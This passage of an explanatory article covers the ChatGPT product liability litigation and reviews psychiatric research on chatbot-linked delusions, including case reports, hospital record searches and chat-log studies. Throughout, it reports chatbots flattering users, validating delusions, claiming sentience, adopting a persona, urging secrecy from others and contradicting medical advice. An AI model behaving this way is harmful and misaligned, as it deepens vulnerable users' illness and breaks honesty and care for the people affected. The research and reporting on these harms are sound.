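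The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), is now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Microsoft is also a defendant. In August 2026 Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). One of the co-leads, Rachel Lanier, had recently helped win a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube in a social media addiction case, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

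The firm counted 19 coordinated suits at the time of her appointment. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, The San Francisco Focal reported. They include a suit over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Two people who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic, and who are now recovering, filed the other two. The claims in the three suits include deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide, so Fox's lawyers are still pursuing that theory, whatever its status in her own case.

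OpenAI also faces suits outside Schulman's control. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death case over two deaths because the state proceeding would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company separately on 14 October. A federal court could therefore rule on some of OpenAI's defences before Schulman does, though its rulings on California law would not bind him.

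As of early December 2026, Schulman has published no decision on whether ChatGPT is a product, and Fox's case has no published trial date. Judges in large coordinated proceedings often try a few test cases first, and the results tend to shape settlements in the others. If Schulman does the same, Fox may wait a long time for a jury trial unless her case is among those chosen.

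## Whether chatbots can cause delusions

Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional. Fox's lawyers say it can. Tech Justice Law Project says the survivors it represents have delusional disorders "induced by" ChatGPT.

Some clinicians partly agree with the lawyers. Joseph Pierre and three other psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) treated a woman who became delusional while using ChatGPT and had never been psychotic before. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, they think her case shows that people with no history of psychosis can sometimes develop delusional thinking during immersive chatbot use. This claim is weaker than the lawyers' because she had several other risk factors.

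Keith Sakata, also a UCSF psychiatrist, thinks that chatbots mostly worsen an illness that has already begun. By September 2025 he had counted a dozen patients ill enough to need hospital care, according to a WIRED article quoted in the mailing-list post *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. Many had other risk factors, such as mental illness, drug use or an infection, and all had recently become obsessed with chatbots. According to Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he sees the psychosis as "less A.I.-induced than A.I.-assisted". Sakata compares it to folie à deux, in which two people with early delusions reinforce each other. But a doctor who first meets people in hospital cannot easily tell whether the delusion or the heavy chatbot use came first.

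James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told WIRED that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better, which is close to the term Fox's lawyers use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that "psychosis" is a poor fit because most reported cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that most of the 97 mental health professionals who responded in early 2026 reject "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnosis but take the clinical concerns seriously.

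Calling a case "delusions" or "psychosis" doesn't establish whether a chatbot caused it. A chatbot could bring on delusions alone, or play no part in a full psychosis. Neither term describes mania very well, and an acute manic episode is the only recognised condition that any published account attributes to Ceccanti.

Patients have long believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages, and the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places chatbots in the same pattern. Unlike radios, however, chatbots answer the user. Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, said in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* that no earlier technology had simulated human relationships.

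### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose a mechanism they call the "amplification spiral", which combines three tendencies of chatbots: copying the user's way of writing, agreeing with the user, and producing new material that fits the user's history and ideas.

Suppose a man writes that he senses a mind behind the replies. The chatbot picks up his wording, so it seems like a kindred spirit to him, and tells him he has noticed something important. It adds to the idea, perhaps with a name for the mind or a reason why it chose him. His next message builds on this expanded belief. The chatbot's memory can carry the name and the story into the next day's conversation. Nobody objects, and after hundreds of exchanges the man may believe something he would once have laughed at.

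Each part of this has some support. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which flattering replies made people more certain of their beliefs. But nobody has shown that the parts combine to produce delusions in real users. The paper reviews other people's work and states that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The headline of Harrison Dupré's Futurism article about it, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), is therefore too strong, although the article itself presents the spiral as a proposal.

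The spiral also doesn't explain why most heavy users stay well. Augustin and colleagues look to the user for an explanation and distinguish two roles for the chatbot. An "amplifier" worsens symptoms a person already has, and a "catalyst" brings on new ones in someone who was healthy. Most of Sakata's patients sound like amplifier cases. Fox's lawyers need something closer to a catalyst to argue that ChatGPT started her husband's illness, but an amplifier might be enough to show that it contributed.

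### Published cases

The UCSF patient was a 26-year-old medical professional who took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and had a history of depression and anxiety. As Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe in *You're Not Crazy*, she started using GPT-4o after 36 hours with little sleep and asked it to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. At first the chatbot warned her that it could not replace him. By the end of another sleepless night it was telling her, "You're not crazy", and she was in hospital within hours. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication.

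Three months later she relapsed. She had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep while travelling and gone back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped form the first delusions, but they accept that the relapse suggests a smaller role for the chatbot. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the paper, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

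A Danish case from 2026 is harder to attribute to causes other than the chatbot. A man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs, and his physical tests were normal. He was under strain from his thesis and illness in his family. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT for a psychological assessment, and over the following weeks became convinced that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him to keep his ideas from people who didn't understand. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, so sleep loss is an unlikely explanation. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full-time.

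He is sure it would never have happened without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists agree, though they acknowledge that nobody can know how he would have fared without it. They finally diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. A first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties without much warning, so he might have fallen ill that spring anyway.

Other case reports fit Sakata's view better. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania followed drug use. ChatGPT reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it did not start the episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for a first psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

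### Searches of psychiatric records

Hospital records give a less selective picture than published case reports, because doctors tend to publish striking cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients, about 0.013% of the total, who had a psychotic diagnosis and whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse.

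Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 other patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. This difference seems to favour the plaintiffs, but a first psychotic episode is not necessarily a first psychiatric illness. Of the 28, 25 had a record of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in psychiatric hospital before. Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases and a catalyst in three. In another six, AI was only the subject of the delusion.

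Three is a small number, but it suggests that catalyst cases may exist. The classification could be wrong in either direction, because it relies on what doctors happened to record and on categories that nobody has validated clinically. Doctors may also question new patients more closely about what set off their illness, which would inflate the share of first episodes.

The notes on 24 of the 28 patients were written after the release of GPT-4o, though that period makes up only a little over half of the time searched. This suggests a possible link to GPT-4o, but by then many more people were using ChatGPT and doctors had started to hear about the problem.

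The same records are evidence against using "AI delusional disorder" as a general name. None of the 28 had a diagnosis of delusional disorder, while seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. MacCabe's point may apply to the cases in the press but not to patients in hospital.

A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients up to June 2025 and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions. It also found 32 who had used chatbots in ways that looked helpful. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the search and had predicted chatbot-related delusions in 2023, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. Because the search covered only psychiatric patients, it can't show much about people who were well.

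### Chat logs and tests of models

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied what chatbots wrote to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. The researchers used another language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched those of the human majority 77.9% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

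They found that after a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to present itself as sentient within the next three messages. So even if Ceccanti suggested SEL first, GPT-4o would probably have readily adopted that persona. When a chatbot claimed sentience, the rest of the conversation ran more than 50% longer on average. The claims may have held people's attention, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the claims.

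Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so the 70% figure is limited evidence that flattery caused the delusions. GPT-4o may have flattered nearly everyone that much, in which case something else must explain why these 19 users became delusional.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from users, relatives and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Only 5.9% of all accounts mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, although 32.4% mentioned some earlier mental illness. In most of the dated accounts, harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period followed the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the extension of ChatGPT's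 memory, but that rising use could also explain the timing.

People chose to send in these accounts, and nobody verified them. The low figure for earlier psychosis is probably an underestimate, since a relative may not know about an old diagnosis and the form did not systematically ask about one. The accounts came through the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied some of Moore and colleagues' logs, so the two studies are not fully independent. Morrin and a co-author, Thomas Pollak, have funding from OpenAI for other mental health research.

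Tests with simulated users avoid some of these problems, because researchers can send the same messages to every model. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) had simulated users express increasingly delusional ideas. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that all the models reinforced delusions to some degree, and more often when the user only hinted at the belief. This would matter for someone like Ceccanti, whose talk of time paradoxes could look like a hobby.

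In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how a long conversation changes a model's replies to delusional beliefs. According to Bergson and colleagues' summary of such work, GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge the user. These tests are good evidence that GPT-4o had the weakness Fox's lawyers describe and that OpenAI could reduce it. They can't show how the replies affect a person's mental health, because the users were simulated.

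### What OpenAI's estimate can't show

Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, turned OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, into a headcount:

800,000,000 weekly users × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week.

This figure includes people who would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT. In any group of 800 million, some people would be psychotic or manic in a given week whether or not they had ever used a chatbot, and many of them would write to ChatGPT about it. One has to subtract them to find the number of people whom ChatGPT has made ill.

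If the underlying rate were, hypothetically, 0.05%, it would account for 400,000 people and leave 160,000 extra cases. If it were 0.07%, there would be no extra cases. If it were 0.09%, we would expect 720,000 cases, and ChatGPT's users would look healthier than expected. OpenAI's figure is compatible with all three rates. Only a comparison group of similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, or who used a version that flattered them less, could show which is closest.

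Detection errors add to the problem. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in 4,000 healthy users, about 200,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. The method could also miss people whose messages seemed ordinary, and a weekly count leaves out anyone who was ill only in other weeks.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. The match is probably a coincidence, because they counted patients with a diagnosis over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users with possible signs in one week.

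### Ceccanti's illness

Ceccanti's delusions closely resemble the ones in these studies. Of the 102 delusional cases Morrin and colleagues examined, 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious, the most common theme, and 16 involved a supposed scientific discovery. Ceccanti's delusions included both themes. Delusions often draw on whatever occupies a person, so the theme alone is weak evidence of cause. ChatGPT's replies are better evidence, because it praised his theories and, according to his lawyers, answered as SEL, taking part in the delusion as well as being its subject.

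His reported lack of earlier psychosis also helps Fox, though less than it might seem. Pierre and colleagues warn that cases reported in the media may involve mild or undiagnosed illness that only a careful clinical history would reveal. An interview published by Harvard University (2026) makes the same point about a family history of delusions or schizophrenia.

Ceccanti was 48, which is late for a first psychosis or mania. His age makes an ordinary first episode less likely than in the 26-year-old at UCSF, which is some reason to look for an outside cause. But doctors who see a first episode at that age usually look for a physical cause, and Ceccanti had learned only months earlier that he had diabetes. Very high or low blood sugar can cause confusion, but it is a poor explanation for an elaborate belief that lasted for months. The diagnosis may still have contributed through stress or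 time spent at home.

The effect of lost sleep is harder to separate from that of the chatbot. Too little sleep can set off mania, and mania makes people sleep less. If Ceccanti was staying up to talk to SEL, the lost sleep was one way ChatGPT harmed him. If he had already stopped needing sleep, the long nights with ChatGPT may have been a symptom of mania.

The same doubt applies to his 12 hours a day with ChatGPT, since a man in the early stages of mania might spend that long on almost anything. His heaviest use began long after GPT-4o's release but about ten days before OpenAI updated the model on 27 March 2025, so that update can't have started it.

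Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist and co-author of the chat-log study, told Scientific American for *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can spark a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Something like this seems the most plausible explanation of Ceccanti's case. ChatGPT very likely made his beliefs stronger and more elaborate, but it is much less certain whether he would have stayed well without it.

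### Whether stopping made him worse

Fox's lawyers also say that Ceccanti suffered withdrawal, mainly because both of his crises apparently came soon after he stopped using ChatGPT.

Alcohol withdrawal has a known physical basis. The brain adapts to heavy drinking, and a person who stops suddenly can become confused and hallucinate within days. None of the studies above tested for a comparable effect in people who stop using chatbots. Morrin and colleagues recorded compulsive use in 13% of their accounts, which suggests that some people find it hard to stop, but not that stopping makes them psychotic. A psychological reaction is more plausible, since distress at abandoning SEL could have worsened an existing illness.

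The other reading is that his illness was already getting worse, which is why the people around him pressed him to stop using ChatGPT. Untreated mania can last for weeks or months, so a crisis could easily have followed the break even if the break didn't contribute to it.

Ceccanti's improvement in the psychiatric facility fits both readings, because he was presumably away from ChatGPT and receiving treatment at the same time. A short improvement can also be misleading. The Danish patient left hospital on the fifth day and later said that he had still been psychotic but had known what to say to be discharged. If Ceccanti was also still ill when he left after a week, his crises in June and August may have been a single episode.

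A continuing illness seems the more likely explanation for what happened in June, but too little is known about August to say. A continuing illness would weaken the claim that Ceccanti was addicted to ChatGPT, but the chatbot could still have contributed to the illness in the months before he stopped using it.
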